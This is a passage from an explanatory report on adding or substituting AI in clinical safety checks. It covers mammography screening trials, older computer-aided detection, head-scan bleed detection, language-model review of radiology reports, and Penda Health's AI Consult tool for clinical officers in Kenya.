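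Removing a reader also creates more arbitration work. In the companion study, ordinary readings fell by 46%, but arbitrations rose by 60%. If each arbitration is assumed to take as long as five readings, the total time fell by 32%. In the study with live arbitration, arbitrations rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. The increase was 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and 22% at the one that already arbitrated every recall, so the first centre would have to reorganise its work much more than the second.

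A 32% saving in reading time could be a much smaller saving for radiologists, who are in short supply, because some services let radiographers do ordinary readings but not arbitrations. Services would also still need two people to read the images the AI couldn't process, which were 8.7% of the total in London.

### Replacing a reader on paper

ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study by Dembrower and colleagues (2023), can be used to compare replacing the second reader with AI and keeping both readers. It included about 55,000 women, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening*. Two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI's output. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that images went to a consensus conference if the AI's score exceeded a preset threshold, even when neither radiologist had flagged them. The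 researchers could therefore work out which cancers each combination of readers would have sent to the conference.

Two radiologists found 250 cancers, one radiologist and the AI found 261, and two radiologists and the AI found 269. Replacing the second radiologist with the AI therefore raised detection by 11 cancers, while adding the AI to both radiologists raised it by 19. With the AI in use, dropping the second radiologist meant finding eight fewer cancers in this study, or 3% of the total. That is a small loss for a programme that can't find enough readers, but a programme that has them could find more cancers by keeping them.

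A Spanish trial called AITIC went further and tested an AI strategy that removed both readers from most cases. Elías-Cabot and colleagues studied 31,301 women in Córdoba, using the same program as in MASAI. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the AI strategy classified images that scored 1 to 7 as normal without anyone looking at them. Two radiologists with AI support read the rest. Two radiologists without AI also read every woman's images in the usual way, so no woman depended on the AI alone.

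The AI strategy left 19,917 women's images unread and cut the number of readings by 64%. It found 228 cancers, compared with 198 for standard double reading, but it also recalled 5.5% of women instead of 4.8%. The cancer.fr page of the same title (2026) gives the relative increase in recalls as 15%, with a margin of error from 9% to 21%. The researchers had set a limit of 5% for this increase, so the strategy failed the non-inferiority test for recalls.

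Of the 252 cancers that either strategy found, the AI strategy missed 24. Eleven were among the images that nobody would have read, or about one in every 1,800 such images. Most of these 11 were subtle, and nine were in women who had tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that images the breast in layers from several angles. The other 13 went to two radiologists with AI support, who did not recall the women. The standard readers did recall them, although ordinary variation between readers may explain the difference.

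On these numbers, a person who read all the low-scoring images would have to look at about 1,800 of them to find one cancer, and would have trouble staying alert. That is a fair argument for letting the AI clear them. But the 11 women are only those whose cancers the standard readers caught, and others with low scores may have had cancers that everybody missed. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that the researchers want further study of the legal and safety questions before anyone leaves images unread in practice.

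ScreenTrustCAD and AITIC both applied the old and new methods to the same women, which makes the comparison precise because both methods were tested on the same tumours. But a woman whose cancer only one method found still got treatment, so her cancer could never appear later as an interval cancer. Neither study can therefore show how many interval cancers the AI arrangement would have led to. Because two people without AI still read every image, the studies also can't show how a person reads as the only human check.

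### The EDITH trial

The British EDITH trial, which began recruiting in November 2026, should answer some of these questions. It will have about 220,000 women in each of three arms: double reading, one reader followed by the AI, and AI triage. Zhang reports that the NHS will change its procedures only if reading with AI proves as safe and effective as current practice.

According to ISRCTN, the trial assigns each whole clinic day to one of three arms, and every centre uses all three. Each centre is randomly assigned one AI product. The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported plans to test five. Women whose images the AI can't read get two human readers but are still counted in their original arm, so the results will cover each arrangement as a whole, including these cases. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) adds that women can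 opt out, and that each centre will start with a short period when two people read the images and may also consult the AI.

The main outcomes are the number of cancers found and the number of women recalled. The researchers consider a difference of at least one cancer per 1,000 women meaningful and will accept up to two additional recalls per 1,000. One cancer per 1,000 is about the difference that MASAI found in its interim analysis. It is also about an eighth of the cancers that English screening finds, so a somewhat smaller fall in detection would matter a great deal to patients even though it would not meet this threshold.

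Interval cancers are a secondary outcome in EDITH, but they may be the most informative. If about three women in 1,000 have an interval cancer within three years, which Kelly and colleagues took as a typical British figure, each arm of EDITH will have around 660. MASAI had fewer than 100 in each group. By a rough calculation, EDITH could measure the change in interval cancers to within about 11%, enough to detect a moderate increase that MASAI could have missed.

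EDITH can also test how people behave when they are the only human reader. The researchers plan to record how reading performance varies with experience, batch length and time spent on the batch, in a live service where cancer is rare and mistakes have consequences. Where the AI reads second, the human decides first, but in the triage arm readers already know the AI's result. A difference between these arms could indicate whether seeing the AI's result first makes readers less careful, although the arms also differ in how many people read each image. The arbitration figures will show whether British arbitrators dismiss the AI's findings as often in real clinics as they did in the London study.

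Apart from the short set-up period, though, no arm gives every woman two human readers and an AI. In the triage arm, only women with high AI scores get all three. EDITH will therefore compare today's double reading with arrangements that remove the second reader for many women, but it won't show how much better two readers and an AI would be for everyone. It will also provide little evidence about how readers' skills change over a decade.

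The trial is due to recruit until November 2028, and the last women won't have completed three years of follow-up until late 2031. The main analysis will come earlier, before the interval cancer data are available, so the NHS may face pressure to decide based on detection and recall alone. The Royal College of Radiologists is right that the trial can't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

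### Better results in ordinary years

The case for replacing the second reader is stronger than the comparison with aviation might suggest. No evidence from real flights shows that flying airliners with one pilot at the controls is as safe as flying with two, but in a large randomised trial of screening, most women had one human reader and did no worse. The paper comparisons agree with the trial, and in the German PRAIM study, radiologists supported by AI in a double-reading programme also found more cancers. In the NHS data, the second reader found only about a tenth of what the first had missed. Britain has too few radiologists to fill existing posts, so requiring two to read every normal mammogram takes time from other patients.

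It is less clear how far these results apply to other products and countries. MASAI and the Spanish trial both used Transpara, and the two NHS studies both used Google's system, so there is less evidence on other products than one might expect from the number of participants. Swedish radiologists recall about half as many women as British ones do. Sweden also screens women more often than Britain, which screens them every three years, so a cancer missed by a lone reader would have more time to grow in Britain.

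The results also come from a single round of screening with AI. When a programme first adopts a more sensitive method, it finds tumours that earlier rounds missed. This can only happen once, so detection may be less impressive in the second and third rounds. The readers in these studies had also trained in double-reading services, and most were new to AI, so their habits may change as they get used to it.

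The hardest risk to assess is a fault that affects many women at once. Kelly and colleagues found a mild example when they ran the AI at 12 London sites in late 2023 and early 2024 without showing readers its results. They had set its threshold using images from around 2016. The AI flagged 11.3% of women at one service, where the first reader recalled 3.8%, and 12.3% at the other, where the first reader recalled 5.3%. After about two weeks, the researchers changed the threshold, which lowered the AI's rates to 6.7% and 10%. They suspected several causes, including newer X-ray machines. In the older data, the AI had flagged 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one from the same manufacturer.

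This fault was easy to notice because it produced too many alarms. The opposite fault, in which a software update or a new machine made the AI's scores too low, would be more dangerous. If the AI were only a second reader, the programme would lose one check, but a human would still read the woman's mammogram carefully. In a triage system like MASAI's, the low score would also cancel the second human reading and give the remaining reader a false indication that there was little to find. A single fault would then weaken all the checks at once, which defence in depth is meant to prevent.

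A programme might notice a drop in the AI's recall rate, but Kelly and colleagues saw the rate swing widely from week to week even when nothing was wrong, so a real drop could be missed. If it was, the first clear sign of a problem would be a rise in interval cancers a year or more later. Under double reading, two people would have kept reading every image in the meantime.

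## What happens when AI is added to image reading and no reader is removed?

If a service keeps all its readers and adds a computer, a fault in the computer should at worst leave patients with the protection they had before, provided the readers still work as carefully as they did. American radiologists tested this from the late 1990s, when those who read mammograms without a second reader began using computer-aided detection (CAD), the same kind of marking program as in the British prompt experiments. Germany has since tried a newer tool in a screening programme that kept both human readers.

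### Computer-aided detection in American clinics

The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography in 1998. Radiologists took it up quickly after 2002, when Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, raised its payments for using it. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that American radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001 and for 74% of those in the Medicare population by 2008. CAD eventually cost more than $400 million a year.

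NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) describes the first large study of computer-aided detection (CAD) in everyday use. Joshua Fenton and colleagues studied 222,135 women at 43 centres, seven of which introduced CAD between 1998 and 2002. With CAD, radiologists recalled 32% more women and 20% more women had a biopsy, but there was no clear improvement in early detection. Fenton's team estimated that for each additional woman diagnosed because of CAD, radiologists recalled 156 women without cancer.

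The harm looked smaller in a later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres, as summarised in NEJM Clinician. At centres that adopted CAD, the recall rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, and sensitivity did not change.

Lehman and colleagues then compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, all from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 screens either way. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was almost the same. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference, so inexperience doesn't explain the lack of benefit. Radiologists using CAD did find more ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), an early cancer confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous.

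Of the radiologists, 107 read some mammograms with CAD and some without. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it, which suggests that the added check made them worse. The evidence is not strong, because they read only 12% of their mammograms without CAD, and at average rates those would have included about 230 cancers. They may also have used CAD for the more difficult images.

An experiment by Stephen Taplin and colleagues suggests how an added check could lower sensitivity. According to Patient Care Online's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer*, 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms twice, six months apart, once with computer-aided detection (CAD) and once without. Of the cancers the program marked, they found 83.1% with CAD and 82.7% without it. Of the cancers it left unmarked, they found 30.1% with CAD and 37.4% without it. The marks hardly helped,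 but when a mark was missing, the radiologists missed about a fifth of the cancers they would otherwise have found. The British experiments showed a similar pattern.

The marks probably helped so little because there were so many of them. NIH reports that a radiologist had to consider about 2,000 marks on something harmless for every mark on a real cancer.

These studies describe software that is about 20 years old. Newer tools also rate how suspicious a finding is, as Constantin notes in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (2026), so they can flag very few images. Some show their warning only after the reader has decided. The failure of CAD is a poor guide to how well current AI detects cancer, but it shows that a program can do well on selected images, be adopted across a country and still add no measurable protection for patients.

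### An alert that waits for the radiologist

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the German study, PRAIM, which involved 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. In the German programme, two radiologists read each woman's images independently. If either suspects cancer, both meet with a head radiologist at a consensus conference to decide whether to recall her. PRAIM kept both readers and the consensus conference.

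For each case, a radiologist could use their usual software or a viewer with built-in AI from the Berlin company Vara. The researchers put a woman in the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists submitted the report from the AI viewer. The AI group had 260,739 women and the control group had 201,079. For 59% of the women in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer.

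The viewer used AI to tag the least suspicious examinations as "normal" in the worklist and to provide a safety-net alert for the most suspicious ones. A safety-net alert is a warning that appears only after a clinician has made a decision that the AI rates as unsafe. In PRAIM, the radiologist read the images first. If they called a high-scoring case unsuspicious, the software showed a warning, marked the suspicious area and prompted them to reconsider. They could then change or keep their decision.

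The table follows the alerts in the AI group.

| Stage | Examinations | Why the number fell |
|---|---|---|
| AI score above the alert threshold | 3,959 | |
| Alert shown | 2,233 | Radiologists using the viewer had already called 1,726 suspicious |
| Alert accepted | 1,077 | Radiologists kept their original decision in 1,156 |
| Woman recalled | 541 | The consensus conference dismissed 536 |
| Cancer found | 204 | Further tests found no cancer in 337 |

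The first drop is harmless because it consists of cases where the radiologist and the AI agreed. The second is harder to judge because some of the 1,156 women whose alerts the radiologists rejected may have had cancer, and only two or three years of follow-up can show how many. In the London arbitration study, about one in 26 of the AI recalls that arbitrators overruled was for a woman with cancer. If the proportion were the same here, the radiologists would have missed about 45 cancers, but the two studies used different AI systems and thresholds.

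The consensus conference then dismissed half of the accepted alerts, as it would many suspicions raised by one person. Of the women recalled after an alert passed both human checks, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all recalled women in the AI group.

Radiologists saw one alert for every 117 women and found one cancer for every 11 alerts. That makes the alerts much easier to take seriously than the CAD marks in the American studies, where there were 2,000 harmless marks for each correct one. The two rates are not directly comparable, though, because a CAD mark could also fall on a cancer that the radiologist had already noticed.

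The 204 cancers made up 12% of the 1,679 found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed them, but this may not be true of all 204. In some cases, the other radiologist may have independently flagged the same woman, which would have led to a consensus conference anyway. Radiologists who know an alert will follow a mistake may also call a doubtful image normal when they would once have called it suspicious. If they change their minds after the alert, the study counts a cancer they would have found alone as one found by the AI.

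### How many more cancers did the AI group find?

Comparing the two groups avoids this problem, because the AI group's total also reflects any cancers missed through less careful reading. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000.

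But nobody assigned women to the groups at random, and the radiologists' habits made the groups harder to compare. Some used the AI viewer to read the cases tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because the AI viewer lacked some tools for examining suspicious areas, such as the ability to enlarge all four images together, and because consensus conferences were easier when everyone had annotated the images in the same software. As a result, the AI group contained too many easy cases, and the researchers had to change their analysis plan.

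The new method gave the most weight to the kinds of cases and pairs of readers that were about equally likely to appear in either group. Before this adjustment, the AI group had 8% more cancers and 16% more recalls than the control group, so the finding of more cancers without more recalls depends on the adjustment being right.

There are good reasons to think the adjustment was roughly right. Several other statistical methods gave similar results, and a test with a fake intervention found almost no effect, as it should have. Eisemann and colleagues also published their data and code so others could check the work. Still, the adjustment could only account for differences the researchers had measured or could infer. Two of the 14 authors also worked for Vara, which had a commercial interest in the outcome. Vara's own article about the study, *PRAIM*, names one of them, Stefan Bunk, as the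 company's chief technology officer.

The benefit of finding the additional cancers is also uncertain. Of the one additional cancer found per 1,000 women, 0.6 were DCIS. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was not statistically significant. Finding DCIS early may prevent some invasive cancers, but it also leads to treatment for women who would never have become ill. PRAIM had no results on interval cancers, which the Swedish MASAI trial measured, so it can't show whether women in the AI group were better protected.

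PRAIM is still far more encouraging than the US results with CAD. Even if only half of the 204 cancers would have been missed without the alerts, the alerts would have raised detection in the AI group by about 6%, and no woman lost a human reader.

### What the "normal" tag may do

Radiologists see the alert after they make their decision, but they can see the "normal" tag beforehand. The software tagged 57% of all examinations, and radiologists could open a list of only those cases and go through them quickly. Their median reading time was 16 seconds for tagged cases and 30 seconds for cases with neither a tag nor a score high enough for an alert. The researchers couldn't measure reading times in the control group, so they can't say how much of the difference came from the tag and how much from the tagged images being easier to read.

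The tag also makes the first opinion less independent. A radiologist who opens an untagged case already knows that the AI did not confidently rate it as normal, even though any alert is still hidden.

The tag was very often right. Across both groups, radiologists found 45 cancers among 262,055 tagged examinations, about one in 5,800, compared with one in 70 among the others. It therefore makes sense for radiologists to spend less time on tagged cases, as long as they don't miss more of the few cancers among them. The table compares the outcomes of these cases in the two groups.

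| Examinations tagged as normal | AI group (154,891) | Control group (107,164) |
|---|---|---|
| Went to a consensus conference | 8,032 (5.2%) | 5,454 (5.1%) |
| Led to a recall | 1,905 (1.2%) | 1,162 (1.1%) |
| Cancer found | 20 (1.3 per 10,000) | 25 (2.3 per 10,000) |

Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among the tagged cases. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36. One would expect such a shortfall if the tag made them search less carefully. But with so few cancers, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 20. The true rate in the AI group could plausibly be anywhere from 70% lower than the control group's to about the same.

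Radiologists could choose which viewer to use, which adds to the doubt. A radiologist who noticed something odd in a tagged case may have switched to the usual software to examine it more closely. If the other radiologist also used the usual software, any cancer would count towards the control group. Some radiologists in the control group may also have seen the tag in the worklist before they switched, so the study did not cleanly compare reading with the tag to reading without it.

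The consensus rates suggest that radiologists did not pass tagged cases without scrutiny. If they had, the AI group would have sent fewer of these cases to a conference than the control group, but the two rates were nearly identical. This is only partly reassuring, because the radiologists in the AI group may have been quicker to call a conference in general. Among cases without a tag, 23% went to a conference in the AI group and 18% in the control group, and accepted alerts explain only about one point of that gap. An equal rate on tagged cases could therefore still be a drop from their usual level. Also, for many of these women, one of the two radiologists was working without the AI viewer and could have asked for the conference.

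Eisemann and colleagues write that labels like this tag "may exploit automation bias" and so reduce unnecessary recalls. The same influence could lead a radiologist to dismiss a real cancer. Even if the shortfall of 16 cancers is real, women as a group would still have gained, because many more cancers were found after alerts. But the comparison includes only cancers that somebody found. Any that both radiologists and the AI missed would appear later as interval cancers.

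The two features also offer little protection against each other's mistakes. If the software wrongly tags a cancer as normal, the radiologist is likely to read the images faster, and an alert is very unlikely to follow. Vara used separate models for the tag and the alert but developed both from the same kind of mammograms, so they may well tend to miss the same cancers. The second radiologist is then the main safeguard, especially if they are reading without the AI.

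PRAIM also included a calculation of what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged cases. Radiologists would have had 57% fewer images to read, and the AI group would still have found 16.7% more cancers than the control group. In September 2026, Vara announced that it had received European clearance for this kind of use in organised screening, in which the AI reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist looking at them. Constantin points out that PRAIM, the company's main study, tested a different arrangement. People read every image, so the study can't show directly how the programme would perform without them.

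### Missed findings on other scans

How much an added AI contributes depends partly on how many people have already read the image. For example, *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* used three AI products and the readings of two radiologists to look for bleeding inside the skull on 3,902 head scans from an emergency radiology department. Experts reviewed every scan that a radiologist or an AI had flagged, and confirmed 176 bleeds.

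The AI products flagged 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed. The second radiologist found 16 of these, leaving eight that only the AI detected. Adding AI to one radiologist would therefore have caught up to 24 more bleeds, or 14% of the total, while adding it to two would have caught up to eight more, or 5%. A hospital using only one of the products would probably gain less.

The review also covered 209 scans that turned out to show no bleeding. According to the review, people could often dismiss the AI's false alarms easily. But the study looked back at old scans, so it doesn't show whether a busy radiologist would have accepted the AI's correct warnings. The London arbitrators did not always accept correct AI warnings.

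Some studies don't measure how much protection AI adds. *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* tested whether AI could detect blood clots in the lungs on 5,042 CT scans that doctors had ordered for other reasons. There were 81 clots, and the AI may have correctly cleared as many as 99.8% of the scans without one. But the evaluation did not compare the AI's findings with the original reports across all the scans, so it doesn't show how many clots the radiologists had missed.

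Researchers have also used language models to check the text of finished reports. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, 4,431 of 95,582 reports from two centres (4.6%) contained at least one confirmed error. The best model in an initial comparison on 10,000 reports had an accuracy of 96%, but a program that never flagged anything would have scored about 95% if errors were equally common in that sample. When errors are this rare, the number of errors caught and the number of false alarms would be much more informative than accuracy.

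False alarms can also make up a much smaller share of warnings in a test set with many errors than in routine use. Suppose a checker catches 75% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct reports. If half of 1,000 reports contain an error, it will raise 375 correct alarms and 25 false ones. If only 4.6% do, it will raise about 35 correct alarms and 48 false ones, so most of its warnings will be wrong. *RadCoT*, which tested another method for checking reports, projects a similar decline in the share of correct warnings under routine conditions. The paper considers the extra work potentially manageable if staff audit reports afterwards or review selected ones before signing them. It recommends using the method for a first check and keeping human review, because the method missed about a quarter of complex interpretation errors.

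A checker that reads only the report's text also cannot detect an abnormality that the radiologist overlooked. It can flag a report that describes a fracture in the left wrist and then recommends treatment for the right, but if the radiologist missed a tumour, a person or an AI that can read images must re-examine them to find it.

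## Can a language model that reviews clinical notes act as a safety net?

At Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, a language model tool called AI Consult reviews a clinician's notes while the patient is still at the clinic. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years, do a year's internship and then diagnose and prescribe on their own, often with no senior colleague to ask. AI Consult therefore adds a check where there was little human redundancy, and it doesn't replace anyone. Researchers have tested it by grading the notes and, more recently, by following up the patients. The notes clearly improved, but it is much less certain that the patients did better.

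### Green, yellow or red

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that Penda introduced in January 2025. The record has five key fields: the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis and the medicines. Whenever an officer finishes typing in one of them and moves on, the system sends everything written so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. It also sends instructions that summarise Kenyan guidelines and describe what Penda's clinics can offer. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action in about three seconds.

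Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the officer can click or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but they can then leave their decision unchanged.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case in which Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, took a four-month-old boy's fever and stuffy nose for a cold. The tool showed a yellow alert about his high heart rate, with advice to check his heart. Njeri listened, heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

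As with the safety-net alert in the German mammography study, the officer commits to an opinion before seeing the AI's, but only within each step. An officer who has just read the AI's comment on the patient's history will write the diagnosis with that comment in mind.

### Too many warnings

People who receive too many warnings start to dismiss them all, including the important ones. Hospitals know this problem, called alert fatigue, well from older prescribing software. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a research review, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug alerts. They were often right to do so. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) found that clinicians overrode 53% of alerts in American outpatient prescribing, and reviewers considered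 about half of those overrides appropriate.

The first version of Penda's AI Consult ran only when the officer pressed a button. This avoided unwanted alerts, but officers used it in fewer than half of consultations in mid-2024. The new version runs automatically, so its designers had to decide when it should interrupt the officer and how serious a problem had to be to justify interrupting.

The engineers first tried running the check when the officer sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had usually explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back. Running it each time the officer left a field solved this, but acknowledging a red alert also counted as leaving a field, which triggered a new check on a half-written note and often another red alert. They had to exclude acknowledgements from the triggers.

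The designers set the thresholds mostly by adding examples to the model's instructions. They made missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, a red alert because an officer can't examine a patient properly without them. Gaps in the patient's history also triggered red alerts at first. These were medically reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required far longer notes than Penda's officers normally write, so the designers made that threshold more lenient. They added the green tick because officers were waiting to see whether an alert was coming.

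Even well-tuned alerts had little effect at first. Penda tracked how often visits ended with a red alert unresolved. For comparison, it ran the model silently for officers without access, recording the alerts they would have seen. In the first weeks, the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups. Penda then appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to coach the others, and told officers how their rate compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among officers with AI Consult but stayed at about 40% in the other group.

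An officer can also clear a red alert by rewriting the note without changing the patient's treatment. Once managers rank staff by their rate of unresolved alerts, a fall in that rate is weaker evidence that care has improved.

### Fewer errors on paper

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave about half of the officers at each clinic access to AI Consult. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which visits involved AI, graded the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. The main results cover the period after the coaching began.

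| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 22% to 41% |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 1% to 19% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% |

Korom and colleagues estimate that AI Consult prevented one treatment error for every 14 visits. Together with the 13% reduction, this implies that the physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without AI and 49% of visits with it. The improvement is worthwhile, but a physician still considered the treatment plan wrong for roughly half of the patients seen with AI.

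A green rating did not rule out errors either. The physicians found a treatment error in 34% of visits where AI Consult's final rating of the treatment was green, compared with 68% where it was red. For the choice of tests, the colour had no clear relation to the error rate. An officer who assumes that green means there is no error will therefore often miss one, which is the error of omission described earlier.

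Some of these errors may be differences of opinion. When two physicians graded the same visit, they agreed only modestly better than chance on whether it contained an error. Random disagreement of this kind makes a real effect harder to detect, so it doesn't explain the improvement, but it does make the absolute error rates uncertain.

OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis. Seven of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI and ten for Penda. Random allocation and blind grading limit how much those interests could have shaped the result. When two OpenAI models graded the notes instead, they found larger reductions in treatment errors, 19% and 22%. Korom and colleagues suggest that notes revised to satisfy one language model may also score well with another, which is a version of the problem of similar models checking each other.

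### Did the officers learn?

In the group with AI Consult, the share of visits in which any field's first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% over the study. It stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. The officers were apparently avoiding some mistakes before the software could point them out. Alerts about the patient's history could also have led to better first diagnoses and treatment plans later in the same visit. But first drafts of the history improved too, so this effect can't explain the whole fall.

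This is encouraging, since people who learn from a safety net are better prepared for when it fails. But the officers may partly have learned to write notes that triggered fewer alerts. Korom and colleagues did not switch the tool off afterwards to find out whether the officers still made fewer mistakes. The rate also worsened again towards the end of the study among the officers who left the most alerts unresolved.

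Even at 35%, red alerts were far more common than the safety-net alerts in the German mammography study. Penda's patients had more problems for a reviewer to find, but an officer who sees five or six patients an hour would still get about two red alerts an hour.

### A trial that followed patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the first randomised trial of AI Consult. The trial ran at 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, enrolled 9,691 of their patients, and included 9,347 of those patients in the main analysis.

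The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or a death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted. Neither the assistants nor the panel knew which patients had seen an officer who used AI.

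Treatment failed slightly more often in the AI arm (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2%) than in the control arm (94 of 4,654, or 2.0%). After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77), but the confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the difference was not statistically significant.

Raw and adjusted results can point in opposite directions when the two groups come from different places. Suppose that AI lowers failures at two clinics, but most of the AI patients attend the clinic where failures are more common:

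| | Clinic A | Clinic B | Both clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 24 of 800 (3.0%) | 2 of 200 (1.0%) | 26 of 1,000 (2.6%) |
| Without AI | 8 of 200 (4.0%) | 12 of 800 (1.5%) | 20 of 1,000 (2.0%) |

These invented patients do better with AI at each clinic but worse with it overall. Something similar may have happened in Kenya, because the researchers randomised officers rather than patients and the mix of clinics differed between the two arms. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI arm and 401 in the control arm, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 and 585. If failures were more common at clinics like Zimmerman, the raw comparison was biased against the AI. A few officers with unusually many failures could also have distorted it.

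The adjusted figure is the better guide because it accounts for differences between the groups and was the trial's main analysis. The estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but the statistical method pulls estimates for clinics with few failures towards the average, so the clinics may differ more than they appear to. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI to one more.

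### Why a real benefit might not show

The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which was ambitious for a tool that had reduced errors on paper by about a sixth. Bilal Mateen, a co-author who works for PATH, the health organisation that sponsored the trial, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

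Many patients in primary care also recover whatever the clinician does, so even a meaningful improvement in clinical reasoning may change outcomes too little to measure, as Alastair Denniston, another co-author, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Patients' own reports can also mislead. In the 2025 study, patients given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (8%) than those given only appropriate ones (12%), perhaps because the first group had got the medicines they wanted.

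Many of the control officers had probably used the AI before. The trial began in the same network four days after the earlier study ended, and Penda had offered the button version to its staff in 2024. If these officers kept what they had learned, the trial would understate the tool's effect.

The trial is therefore weak evidence against a modest benefit, though none of this proves that patients benefited. It is also weak evidence about rare harms, as Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge. There were 14 hospitalisations or deaths in the AI arm and 17 in the control arm, and reviewers attributed none of them to the tool, but the trial could easily have missed a harm that affected one patient in 10,000.

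### Sound alerts, half followed

The trial's expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Officers fully followed 19.5% of the alerts, partly followed 57% and ignored 23%. The panel considered the officer's response unjustified in 72% of cases.

Officers ignored a much smaller share of AI Consult's alerts than the share of older drug alerts that were overridden, but their responses look worse. Reviewers of the American drug alerts thought about half of the overrides were reasonable, whereas the Kenyan panel approved of only 28% of responses to AI Consult. The comparison is loose, because a drug alert usually concerns a single decision, while AI Consult may recommend several things at once. Officers ignored 232 alerts and fully followed 195, so in at least 289 of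 the 716 unjustified responses, the officer must have followed only part of the advice.

Some officers may have had good reasons that they did not write down, such as a patient refusing a test or being unable to pay for it. The panel read the same notes as the model, so it could not see these reasons either. The trial also had no special incentives to use the tool, whereas Penda had coached and ranked its officers during the earlier study.

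Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the 2025 study. In one, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Alerts did not always display reliably that early in the rollout, and Penda could not establish whether the officer saw them. In another, a young adult with chest pain died after seeing an officer without access to the tool. The model had flagged the need for a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but it was running silently, so the officer did not see this.

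Following the AI's advice carries its own risk. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reviewed 1,469 consultations from 2024 that used the button version. They judged 115 of the AI's responses (7.8%) potentially harmful, and 67 of those (58%) influenced the final record. The AI helped reduce the risk in only 118 of the 547 notes (22%) that already contained a safety problem. Follow-up reviews found that the AI's advice had not harmed any patients.

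Officers seemed to follow bad advice more often than good, perhaps more because they and the AI made the same errors than because they deferred to it. When the researchers re-examined the 37 most serious cases, most were omissions, in which the AI had, for example, endorsed a wrong treatment that the officer had already chosen. An officer "follows" such advice by doing nothing, while following good advice means changing a plan. Whether the cause is shared error or deference makes little difference to the patient, because the mistake goes uncorrected in both cases.

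### Fewer patients at risk of diabetes

There was no clear difference between the arms for most of the conditions that the trial tracked. Officers with AI did not prescribe antibiotics or malaria drugs more accurately, or diagnose more high blood pressure or childhood malnutrition. But they classed fewer eligible patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes, 50% compared with 54% in the control arm.

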